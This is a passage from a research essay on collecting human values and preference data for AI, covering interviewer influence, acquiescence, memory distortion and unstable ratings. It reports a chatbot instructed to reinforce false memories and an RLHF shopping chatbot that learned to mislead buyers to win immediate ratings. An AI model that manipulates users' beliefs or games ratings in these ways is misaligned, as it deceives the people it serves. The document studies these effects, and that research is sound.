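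Talking to the chatbot before choosing had a larger effect. These respondents were more supportive on immigration by 0.35 of a point on the seven-point scale, but there was no such effect on tariffs. They also read a line asking them to summarise their thoughts now that they had "thought it through", which may have contributed. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have no clear way to tell whether the quick answer or the considered one is the true attitude.

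People who talked to the chatbot wrote more than twice as much as those who got the fixed question, and gave 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Whether they chose an answer before or after the interview affected which reasons they gave. Supporters of tariffs more often mentioned domestic production if they chose an answer first, and protecting jobs if the interview came first. A developer who drafted principles from each set of interviews could therefore produce principles with different emphases, even though people were assigned to the two groups at random.

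In a similar experiment, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues found less new content (*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, 2026). Their chatbot could ask only one follow-up per question. It got more specific answers and fuller explanations on some questions, but by their statistical measures the added words contained little that other respondents hadn't already said.

Some projects that collect values for AI already ask people to choose first and explain afterwards. OpenAI's collective alignment project had participants rank four responses and then give their reasons. The explanation can't alter a submitted ranking, but it might harden the next one. Anthropic's interviewer makes up its own follow-up questions, so it has more opportunities to influence what people say next. An experiment on immigration and tariffs doesn't directly establish either possibility.

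### Summarising back for approval

Interviewers often tell respondents what they have understood and ask whether it is right. Qualitative researchers call this member checking. They value it because respondents can correct a misunderstanding before it reaches the data, though this depends on respondents being willing to disagree with the interviewer.

Barari and colleagues at the research organisation NORC tested this in July 2024 as part of their experiment with 1,800 people. One group answered open questions about the most important national issue, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. As each person typed, a chatbot sorted the answer into a category and asked them whether the category was correct. Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question, so the researchers could compare the coders' judgments with the respondents'.

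| Question | Respondents confirmed the chatbot's category | Human coders agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important national issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is good or bad | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view of the economy | 96% | 67% |
| Preferred news source | 93% | 61% |
| Main occupation | 92% | 78% |

Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever is suggested. As further evidence, they note that respondents chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers.

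A respondent's approval can be weak evidence that a category is correct, as the figures for people's reasons illustrate. If the coders were right, 67 of every 100 categories were correct and 33 were wrong, but respondents confirmed 96. Even if they confirmed all 67 correct categories, they must also have confirmed 29 of the 33 wrong ones, or 88%. Knowing that a respondent approved a category would therefore raise the chance that it was correct from 67% to at most 70% (67/96).

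But the coders may have been wrong. They had only the typed words, while the respondents knew what they had meant. A coder may have to guess which station a respondent meant by the name of a local channel, so coder error could explain some of the large gap for news sources. If the respondents were always right, whatever they approved would be correct. The truth presumably lies somewhere between the coders always being right and the respondents always being right, and it may differ by question.

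The chatbot's mistakes were seldom far off, though, since people who rejected a category often picked a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. How often each category came up was also fairly close to the results from other versions of the questions. Acquiescence may therefore do little harm when a developer wants to know how common a concern is, but it matters more when the developer wants to know what a particular person meant.

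### Deciding when the answer is complete

Somebody also has to decide when the respondent has finished. Portelli interviewed Ada Pignotti, who was 23 when the Nazis killed her husband and three other relatives in the Fosse Ardeatine massacre in Rome in 1944. After she told him about those days and her life since, they both thought the interview was over. Portelli left the tape running while they chatted about her long struggle to get a small pension. Almost in passing, she mentioned that wherever the widows went, men made advances to them, assuming that a woman without a husband was available.

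The woman Portelli interviewed had no term for sexual harassment when it happened, and the widows had hardly discussed it even with each other. Portelli didn't know to ask about it. He later found confirmation in other interviews. If he had switched off the recorder when he ran out of questions, the interview would have seemed complete without it.

Austin and colleagues told their interview chatbot to continue until it had "a FULL picture" of the person's thinking, but to ask no more than three follow-up questions. The chatbot often combined two questions into one. Only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts, and an analyst could easily assume that the others had no opinion on the part they skipped.

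There are good reasons to limit the number of questions. The version that began with a chatbot interview took a median of 14.5 minutes, compared with under 7 for the closed questions alone, and Barari and colleagues found that the first request to elaborate made people 2 to 3 percentage points more likely to drop out. But respondents may still have more to say when they reach the limit. Pignotti's most surprising remark came unprompted, after the last question.

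### When clarification makes answers more accurate

In standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written and doesn't explain it, so that everyone answers the same question. Conversational interviewing lets the interviewer clarify what a question means, because people can understand the same words differently.

Schober and Conrad tested whether letting interviewers clarify questions improves accuracy in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997). Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from government surveys, and respondents answered from fictional descriptions, so the researchers knew the correct answers. In one description, a household had bought a floor lamp, and the respondent had to say whether it had bought furniture. The survey's definition of furniture excluded lamps, but nobody could tell this from the question.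 When the descriptions clearly fitted the questions, accuracy was almost perfect with or without clarification. When the fit was unclear, clarification raised accuracy by almost 60 percentage points but made interviews much longer.

This is strong evidence that answers can be worse when the interviewer has no part in shaping them. It applies well to one part of AI data work. A developer who asks which response is more "helpful" usually has a definition in mind, and an annotator who can ask whether a polite refusal counts as helpful will apply that definition more accurately. Conversational interviewing may slightly increase interviewer variance, judging by the earlier figures for ρ.

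Schober and Conrad could measure accuracy because the question about the lamp had a right answer before the conversation began. The interviewer was explaining what the survey meant. When a chatbot helps someone work out what they themselves mean by "respectful", there is no definition to check the result against, so the only check is whether the respondent agrees with it.

### What approval of a values card proves

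Moral graph elicitation relies heavily on that agreement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced the method in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024). A chatbot shows the participant a question someone might ask an AI system, such as a request for advice about abortion, and asks what the system should take into account. It then probes what the participant would pay attention to when making such a choice. It uses the replies to draft a "values card", which has a title and a short list of these considerations, and the participant approves the card or asks for changes.

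Participants later read about someone who moved from the value on one card to the value on another and say whether that person became wiser. These judgments link the cards into a graph, which is meant to show which values a model should follow in each kind of situation. Any phrasing the chatbot introduced in one conversation can therefore reach people who took no part in it.

The chatbot contributes to the answer at every step described above. The researchers chose deliberately divisive topics. The chatbot looks for the considerations underneath slogans and rules, and a participant who says only that abortion is a sin hasn't yet given one. Klingefjord and his co-authors take this approach because people who disagree over slogans may care about compatible things. But for some participants the rule itself may be the value, and a card that replaces it with "attention to her relationship with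 God" would reinterpret their answer in a way they hadn't asked for.

It is unclear how far Barari and colleagues' results apply to these cards. A card contains more than a category, so the participant has more to check, and the participant can have it rewritten. But a card is likely to be better written than anything the participant typed, and objecting may seem rude or tiresome after a long and friendly conversation. In the first trial, with about 500 Americans, 89% said the process represented them well, but the same readiness to agree could have raised that figure too.

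Approval shows that a participant saw nothing in the card bad enough to correct, and it is reasonable evidence that the participant endorses the card now. It is much weaker evidence that the participant held that view before the chatbot began asking. Klingefjord and his co-authors could reply that they want values people endorse on reflection, and that the conversation is meant to help people put their values into words. Frisch would probably not object to a card that the participant and the chatbot wrote together.

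Even on that view, the participant might have endorsed a different card just as readily. Suppose the chatbot could have drafted a card about the woman's freedom to decide or one about her ties to her family, and the participant would have approved either. The chatbot would then have made the choice between them. An approval would count for much more if the participant had just rejected a card drafted for someone else.

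## How people reshape past experiences and values in recall

Respondents can also describe the past inaccurately without any steering from the interviewer. Portelli (1989), in *Historia y memoria*, traced one widely shared error in Terni. On 17 March 1949, workers left the town's steelworks to protest against Italy joining NATO. Police shot and killed Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker, in a clash that lasted no more than half an hour. Many of the people Portelli interviewed decades later remembered the death as part of the struggle over layoffs in 1952–53. Nobody died in that struggle, although the steelworks dismissed more than two thousand people and workers built barricades and fought the police for several days.

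When the interviewers pointed out the mistake, people generally carried on with their stories. One interviewee, Antonina Colombi, tried to work out the date from her daughter's age and got about 1950. She also knew that her husband had lost his job in the layoffs and that these had come in two waves, so she moved the first wave back to 1950 to make everything fit. The error also appeared in a well-documented book about the steelworks that drew on workers' accounts.

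Portelli argues that the error is too common and consistent to blame on individual bad memories. Moving the death from 1949 to 1953 gave it a more fitting cause, because a march against NATO seemed too routine for such an important death, and the Italian Communist Party had itself accepted NATO by the time of the interviews. The move also eased a humiliation, since the party's leaders had held the workers back in 1949, but the workers fought in 1953. And because the layoffs divided thousands of lives into a before and an after, they were an obvious place for an event that people had trouble placing elsewhere.

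On this view, the error is evidence of what the death came to mean. A historian needs an independent record of the date to use it that way, and the written records in this case also have faults. The newspaper *Il Messaggero* got Trastulli's first name wrong. Union officials told the court that nobody had organised the demonstration. Some narrators repeated this thirty years later, moving the shooting to the end of a shift, when a crowd would have been leaving anyway.

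Portelli has much stronger evidence for the error than for the reasons behind it. Workers remembered Trastulli themselves, but they also heard about him from one another. Mario Vella, who started at the steelworks in 1954, recalled older men pointing to the wreath where Trastulli fell and telling the young ones that they might owe him their jobs. A single mistaken version could have spread this way, though that wouldn't explain why it caught on.

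### Composing a past one can live with

The Australian historian Alistair Thomson studied how people's stories change along with public memory. He interviewed about twenty working-class veterans of the First World War in Melbourne in the 1980s and published *Anzac Memories* in 1994. The legend of the Anzacs, the soldiers of the Australian and New Zealand Army Corps, celebrates them as brave, resourceful and loyal to their mates. One of the veterans, Fred Farrall, came home with damaged nerves, felt that he had fallen short of this ideal, and stayed away from commemorations for years. In the labour movement he came to see the war as a struggle between empires that had used men like him. By the 1980s the public had more sympathy for soldiers who had suffered, and Farrall was more comfortable speaking as a veteran.

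Thomson calls this composure, in two senses. People compose a story about their past from the language and images their culture offers, and they look for a story that gives them composure, one they can live with. When the public story changes, people may become able to tell a memory that was once shameful, and may find another harder to tell. A review in Australian Book Review describes the veterans' memories as in constant dialogue with conversations at battalion reunions, the solemn language of remembrance ceremonies, and films and television.

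Thomson had no interviews from 1919 to compare with his own, so he had to infer much of the change from what the men told him in the 1980s. According to *ANZAC Memories*, the Australian Historical Association's notice about the book's new edition, he later used newly released repatriation files to question his earlier account of the veterans' lives after the war.

Public opinion about AI has developed over only a few years, but it could affect people's stories in the same way. Someone who first talked to a chatbot in 2022 might now describe that as the day they found a useful tool or the day they began to worry about their job, depending on what has happened since. No one appears to have tested this by comparing later accounts with first impressions recorded at the time.

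### Comparing recalled attitudes with earlier answers

Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, provide the earlier answers that Thomson lacked. The political scientist Gregory Markus used one in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986). The survey began in 1965 with 1,669 American high school seniors from 97 schools and one or both of their parents, and interviewers returned in 1973 and 1982. In both later years, people placed themselves on seven-point scales for issues such as guaranteed jobs, aid to minorities, women's equality and the legalisation of marijuana. In 1982 they also tried to recall their 1973 answers.

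On the specific issues, people's recollections followed their 1982 answers much more closely than their 1973 answers. Once Markus accounted for someone's current position, their earlier answer added very little to his prediction of what they would recall. People remembered somewhat more accurately how liberal or conservative they had been in general.

This comparison probably makes memory look worse than it is. People gave their current and recalled positions in the same interview, so anything peculiar to that day, such as how they understood the question, could affect both. The 1973 answers also contained random error. A man with a moderate view who happened to choose 6 that year could remember his view perfectly and still not reproduce his answer. Some people may not have had a settled view in 1973.

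In 1962, the psychiatrist Daniel Offer and his colleagues interviewed a group of mentally healthy 14-year-old boys. When they questioned 67 of them again at about 48, the men did no better than chance overall at remembering what they had said about their families, dating, religion, discipline and other parts of their lives. *The Altering of Reported Experiences* (2000) reports that nearly half recalled believing at 14 that it was all right for high school students to have sex, but only 15% had said so at the time.

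Chance performance doesn't mean that every answer was wrong. If 15% of boys say yes and 50% of men recall saying yes, and the two are unrelated, the answers will still match half the time:

0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.50

The sample was small and entirely male, and the men had lived through a sexual revolution between the two interviews. The original answers may also have been inaccurate. A 14-year-old talking to an adult about sex in 1962 had good reason to sound more conservative than he was, so some of the men may have remembered their real views rather than what they told the interviewer.

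Recollections can drift within months as well as decades, and values collected for AI are usually only months old. PsyPost's *2016 election study uncovers surprising unconscious memory shifts among voters* (2023) describes a survey of Americans during the primaries, just before the general election and two months after it. People's memories of their earlier opinions of the candidates shifted towards their current opinions, and the vast majority didn't accept that their memories might be wrong.

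Memories of feelings can shift in the same way. *Remembering Facts versus Feelings* describes a study in which supporters of Ross Perot, an independent candidate for US president, rated how hopeful and angry they felt when he suddenly withdrew in July 1992. Perot later re-entered the race, and in November the same people tried to recall those feelings. Their memories were biased towards their opinion of him in November.

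### Working backwards from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories* (1989) that people asked about a past attitude start with their present one, which is easier to bring to mind. They then adjust it if they see reason to think they have changed. Otherwise, they assume that they felt then as they do now.

A simple formula captures the main idea. Let *P* be the past attitude, *N* the present one and *C* the amount by which the person believes they have changed. Suppose they give a weight *w* to genuine memory and the rest to working backwards:

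recalled attitude = *wP* + (1 − *w*)(*N* − *C*)

Subtracting *P* gives the error:

error = (1 − *w*) × [(*N* − *P*) − *C*]

The error is zero if memory is perfect (*w* = 1) or if the person's belief about how much they have changed is right. Suppose someone's support for regulating AI has risen from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and *w* is 0.25. If they believe they haven't changed, the error is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, and they recall their earlier support as 4.5. If they believe it has risen three points, the error is 0.75 × (2 − 3) = −0.75, and they recall it as 2.25. So people can either underestimate or overestimate how much they have changed.

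Ross and Michael Conway demonstrated this kind of exaggeration in 1984 with a study skills course. Students rated their skills and were then randomly assigned to take the course or wait for it. The course did not improve their grades, but those who took it later remembered their original skills as worse than they had said at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such shift. People who take a course expect to improve, and the easiest way to see improvement is to remember their earlier skills as worse than they were.

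This matters for the wording of interviews about AI. "Has your view of AI changed?" lets people rely on their own theory of whether they have changed, while "How has AI changed the way you work?" presupposes a change. And if public opinion has moved one way while most people believe their own views have stayed the same, their errors in recalling their earlier views will all be in the same direction and won't average out.

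### How questions change memory

Questions can affect what people remember as well as what they report. In one experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb in the question. The average estimate was 32 miles per hour with "contacted", 34 with "hit" and 41 with "smashed", according to *Visual memory*, a review of research on the subject.

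People who were unsure of the speed may have taken a hint from the verb, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone's memory changed. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had been asked about speed with the word "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not estimated the speed. The later question didn't mention speed, so a hint about speed can't easily explain the difference, although some students may have inferred the glass from a crash they now thought was severe.

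Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, used misleading questions in an experiment with chatbots. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. A quarter of them were not interviewed, and the rest answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question mentioned the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot. Each person interviewed used either an online form, a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

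The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to reinforce the false details. When someone agreed that there was a camera near the car, it told them they were correct and added that the footage could help catch the robbers. One person doubted that any robber had a tattoo, and the chatbot replied that this did not match its records. That person later reported seeing a tattoo. All participants answered questions about the video at the end of the session, and all but six did so again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that they accepted.

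| What happened after the video | Same session | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who talked to the scripted chatbot did not accept significantly more false details than those who filled in the form. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that chatting itself is a problem. The harm seems to come from a chatbot that confirms wrong answers and embellishes them.

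The gap between the GPT-4 chatbot and no interview also narrowed over the week, from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, because people who had no interview made more errors. They had already answered questions about details such as the tattoo in the first session, and those questions may have caused some of the errors. Participants also believed they were talking to a police chatbot, so some may have trusted the police over what they had seen, without remembering anything differently.

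*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with written material. 180 people were given a news article, and most of them then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Those who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. The paper reports that a misleading summary also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people, and the article had no particular personal importance to them. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the robbery experiment, and no independent team appears to have repeated it.

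Planting a memory of an entire event is much harder than changing a detail. Chan and colleagues cite a replication of the "Lost in the Mall" experiment in which 35% of people reported a false memory of getting lost as a child. However, Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* describes a reanalysis of the same data that found nobody had formed a fully false memory. Many participants were describing real events or had serious doubts about the invented details.

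An interviewer that is eager to sympathise while collecting values could accidentally change how respondents remember their feelings. This would be milder than inventing details of an event, which the interviewer has no reason to do. For example, if a respondent mentions that a chatbot once gave them the wrong dose for a medicine, and the interviewer replies that this must have been frightening, the respondent may later remember being frightened when they had only been annoyed. This is an extrapolation from experiments on robberies and news articles, and the effect could be much smaller for events that people know well.

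Pictures could have a similar influence. In *Visual Reconstruction as Memory Negotiation*, Zhang (2026) proposes that oral historians use AI to draw places that no longer exist and let elderly narrators correct the drawings. Zhang warns that a convincing picture may affect what narrators find plausible, and suggests keeping every version and a record of disagreements. This caution has some basis, since researchers at the MIT Media Lab found that people who saw AI-generated videos made from altered pictures had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the originals again.

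Questioning can also protect a memory. Dando and Adam, in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, had 90 people witness a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered straightforward questions from a chatbot, a third answered questions from a person, and a third weren't questioned. In a detailed interview a week later, the chatbot group correctly recalled an average of 57 details out of 111, compared with 52 for the group questioned by a person and 38 for the group that wasn't questioned. The groups did not differ reliably in how many details they got wrong. The number of made-up details differed between groups but averaged below two per person in each. Recalling something soon after it happens seems to strengthen the memory, as long as the questions don't add anything false.

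### Where AI data collection relies on recall

An annotator comparing two outputs can reread both, so findings about memory for attitudes from nine years ago or robberies from last week barely apply to ordinary preference data. Developers don't need to discount that data because of these findings.

People rely more on memory when they rate a long session after it ends. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman found in 1996 that patients' later ratings of a painful medical procedure depended mostly on the worst moment and the last few minutes, and hardly at all on how long the procedure took. If ratings of chatbots work the same way, a mistake in the final minute could outweigh an hour of good work. The PRISM project reduced this problem by asking people to rate each response as it appeared, though they judged broader qualities only after the conversation ended.

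Interviews rely on recall more than other ways of collecting values do. An interviewer may ask how often people use AI, and their answers can differ from their logged use. An interviewer may also ask for the story behind a value, as a chatbot might when drafting a card for moral graph elicitation. How much an error matters depends on what the developer uses the story for. If a nurse says she values honesty because a doctor once lied to a patient, she may misremember the year or even the doctor and still be telling the truth about what she values now. A developer who wanted to know how often doctors lie, or how long she has held this value, would need better evidence than her story.

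A developer could save people's answers and show them again later instead of relying on their memory. The saved answers would have to be accurate, because Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that people who came to hold false beliefs about their earlier views could change their later views to match.

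### When later judgment is better

People often learn something between an earlier answer and a later one, so a changed answer is not always a distortion, though this section has so far treated it as one. By the 1970s, the workers in Terni knew that years of conflict and mass layoffs had followed the 1949 shooting, which nobody could have known on the day. Someone who praises a chatbot's advice and then follows it may be better able to judge it a month later.

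Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary RLHF can go wrong because people rate advice before they find out how it turned out. Their rating then depends on a prediction, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. In simplified form:

immediate rating = sum over outcomes *s* of *q*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

hindsight rating = sum over outcomes *s* of *p*(*s*) × *U*(*s*)

*U*(*s*) is the value of an outcome to the user. *q*(*s*) is the probability the user gives it after talking to the chatbot, and *p*(*s*) is its probability in a simulation that ignores what the chatbot told them. Suppose a buyer wants a television with 8K resolution and values a set at +1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot persuades them the set is 90% likely to have 8K, its rating is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the set lacks 8K, the hindsight rating is −1. Training on the first rating rewards a chatbot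 for raising people's hopes, which training on the hindsight rating avoids. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulation doesn't have to be free of mistakes, because the chatbot isn't rewarded for causing them.

Researchers trained two versions of a shopping chatbot, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings given after a simulated outcome. Two hundred people then each tried one version. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

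| Result in the human study | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would not have known that one chatbot was misleading people. Unlike most memory research, this result is direct evidence about AI feedback, and it gives developers a strong reason to ask people again once they know more. The training used no human hindsight, though, because a larger language model played the buyers and judged the chatbots. People took part only in the tests.

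The second rating also did not depend much on memory. The whole task took place in one session, and the researchers told buyers what they needed to know, so nobody had to recall how satisfied they had been a month earlier. Asking buyers what they thought of the advice at the time is different from asking what they think of it now that the television has arrived, and Liang and colleagues have shown the value of the second question. Its weakness is that people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Sound advice can end badly through bad luck, and a single disappointed buyer may not be able to distinguish that from bad advice.

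In many of the conversations where a chatbot's values matter most, users can't check the quality of its advice the way a buyer can check whether a television has 8K resolution. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave a marriage will know much more about the decision five years later, but they may also have made up a story in which they chose correctly. Their rating of the advice will draw on both.

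## Preferences formed in the act of answering

Comparing a recollection with an earlier answer makes sense only if the earlier answer expressed a view. An annotator who has never wondered whether a chatbot should comment on a user's weight still has to choose one of two outputs. In the dataset, that choice looks the same as the choice of someone who has held a view for years.

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this problem in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, people's answers in one interview poorly predicted their answers in the next. Their answers differed no more after four years than after two, which suggested that people weren't gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that some people held firm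 views on such an issue and the rest answered more or less at random, giving what he called non-attitudes.

Suppose a share *s* of people hold firm views on a yes-or-no question and everyone else tosses a coin. Then

chance of the same answer twice = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2

If only 30% of people hold firm views and the rest choose between two options at random, 65% will still give the same answer when asked again. But people who change their answers may still have an opinion. The political scientist Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of this instability, because someone with a steady view may waver between two options that both fit it badly.

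The psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often build a preference when asked for it, out of whatever seems relevant, and that the way of asking affects what they build. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had found in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because the person is responding to real considerations, though another question might have brought out different ones.

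John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), proposed that people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from the few that come to mind. Suppose a survey interviewer asks Maria whether chatbots should give medical advice. She has three considerations in favour (doctors are expensive, a chatbot once helped her sister, adults can judge advice for themselves) and two against (chatbots make mistakes, and they can't examine anyone). Three of the five come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. Seven of the ten possible sets of three favour medical advice, so she says yes 70% of the time. If the interviewer asks her twice, she gives the same answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

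Now suppose Maria has just read about a chatbot's mistake, so that consideration is certain to come to mind. The other two she recalls come from the remaining four, and in only three of the six possible pairs are both considerations in favour. She now says yes 50% of the time, although she holds the same considerations as before.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to AI feedback by sorting annotators' answers into four categories. They reason that a genuine preference should stay the same when irrelevant details change, such as the day, the wording or the order of the options. They couldn't classify an answer on its own, so they looked for cases where one person had rated the same thing more than once. The table shows how they classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM, the dataset of live conversations that participants scored from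 1 to 100.

| Category | Example | Cases | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A model merely repeated the user's question and got 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
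| Genuine but unsettled preference | A model agreed with a user's view of people who lead insurrections and got 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues also used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated, and counted a gap of 15 points or more between the ratings as an inconsistency. They found such gaps in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM and 100% of those in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The way the researchers matched the pairs explains a good deal of these percentages.

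PRISM had 136 gaps. All but one involved identical prompts, but only 65 involved identical responses. In the other 71, a person had scored two different responses and may have thought one was better. Of the 65 with identical responses, 44 also came from the same model. The table shows these 44 cases, where the quality of the response can't explain the gap.

PRISM participants may have scored identical exchanges differently because the responses shown alongside them had changed. Participants rated opening responses next to as many as three others, so a greeting that looked fine in one conversation might have looked curt beside a warmer one in another. The slider also didn't show its number, so nobody could aim for the score they had given before. The 44 cases can't provide an error rate, because the researchers selected only identical exchanges that people had scored inconsistently.

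The cases also provide little evidence about values. Eighteen involved generic exchanges such as greetings and thanks, and only four involved ethical or political content. All eighteen were classified as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as some support for their categories. But they had defined a non-attitude partly by whether the content gave anyone a plausible reason to have a preference, so the definition largely guaranteed this result.

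The 100% for PluriHarms presumably means that every pair of prompts had at least one annotator who gave the two prompts very different scores, which is almost inevitable when 90 or more people rate each pair. It can't mean that every annotator was inconsistent. In one pair, both prompts asked about the education of executives at the bank Goldman Sachs, and 89 of 100 annotators scored them within 15 points of each other.

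No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared ratings of similar prompts instead. Their detailed analysis covers seven pairs of prompts, but they judged that four pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of a child someone wanted to deceive. On the other three pairs, which are a better test of consistency, 70.8% of annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart.

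Even these three pairs may not be fully equivalent. Two prompts asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses, but only one added that the researcher would not exploit them. Elsewhere, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated safety purpose as a reason for a lower harm rating. Yet one annotator rated the prompt with the reassurance 93 and the one without it 12, a gap that is hard to explain by any difference in meaning. Response quality can't explain it either, because annotators were rating prompts here, not responses.

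The researchers also found that annotators whose ratings varied more within a topic rated prompts an average of 13 points less harmful. They conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise around a shared average. However, their measure may make careful annotators look inconsistent, because someone who separates mild prompts about privacy from severe ones will have widely spread ratings on that topic. The 16.7% is better evidence that wording affects judgments of harm, though it is based on only three pairs.

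### Asking the same question again

Repeating an identical question avoids the problem of matching. In a 2023 study of moral dilemmas by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, between 8% and 20% of participants changed their verdict when asked again whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues used a task more like preference labelling. They asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney.

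Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 scenarios in each. Six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in varying positions. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. When one patient had a clear advantage, people made their usual choice more than 99% of the time. In the three controversial scenarios, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 chose the same patient every time in all six scenarios.

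In one controversial scenario, participants chose between two patients. The first would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours, but was obese and had waited only three years. Participants split 53% to 47% overall, and the average person made their own usual choice 86% of the time. This measure can't fall below 50%, so it makes answers look more stable than a simple retest would. Someone who picks one patient 86% of the time gives the same answer twice only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

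Haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers changed. In this scenario, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the others. They also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, and found that people wavered more when the two patients' weighted totals were close.

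A person who finds two patients equally deserving may choose differently on different days while applying the same principles. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients would care which of them was chosen. A system trained on one day's answer could learn a rule about who gets a kidney from what was nearly a tie.

They also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible comparisons, hardly more than the 73% for models of different people. But even models trained on artificial answers that followed one fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, so imperfect modelling may account for about half of the apparent change within a person.

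Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney task with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Roughly half the participants belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer facts about the patients over the sessions. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

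Retests of labels on chatbot outputs are much rarer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, most of whose methods sections didn't even report how much annotators agreed with one another. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use personal details, includes a small retest. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one response in each pair drew on information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

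| Original choice | Same response preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The sample is too small to establish that strong preferences are more stable than weak ones, though they probably are. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who changed their answers may have moved to a tie rather than reversed their preference. The researchers chose pairs whose responses differed substantially, so answers in ordinary labelling could be either more or less stable than these.

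Leaving ties aside, Converse's model gives 68% if people were sure about 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest (0.36 + 0.64/2). The figure would also be 68% if people leaned towards one response in every pair and chose it 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Developers can learn little from the answers if most are coin tosses, but if people have leanings, enough repeated answers will reveal every one. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities with many sessions, but not with two. In the kidney scenario above, 15 people always made the same choice, a few split almost evenly, and most fell somewhere in between. That looks more like leanings of different strengths than like a firm group and a random group.

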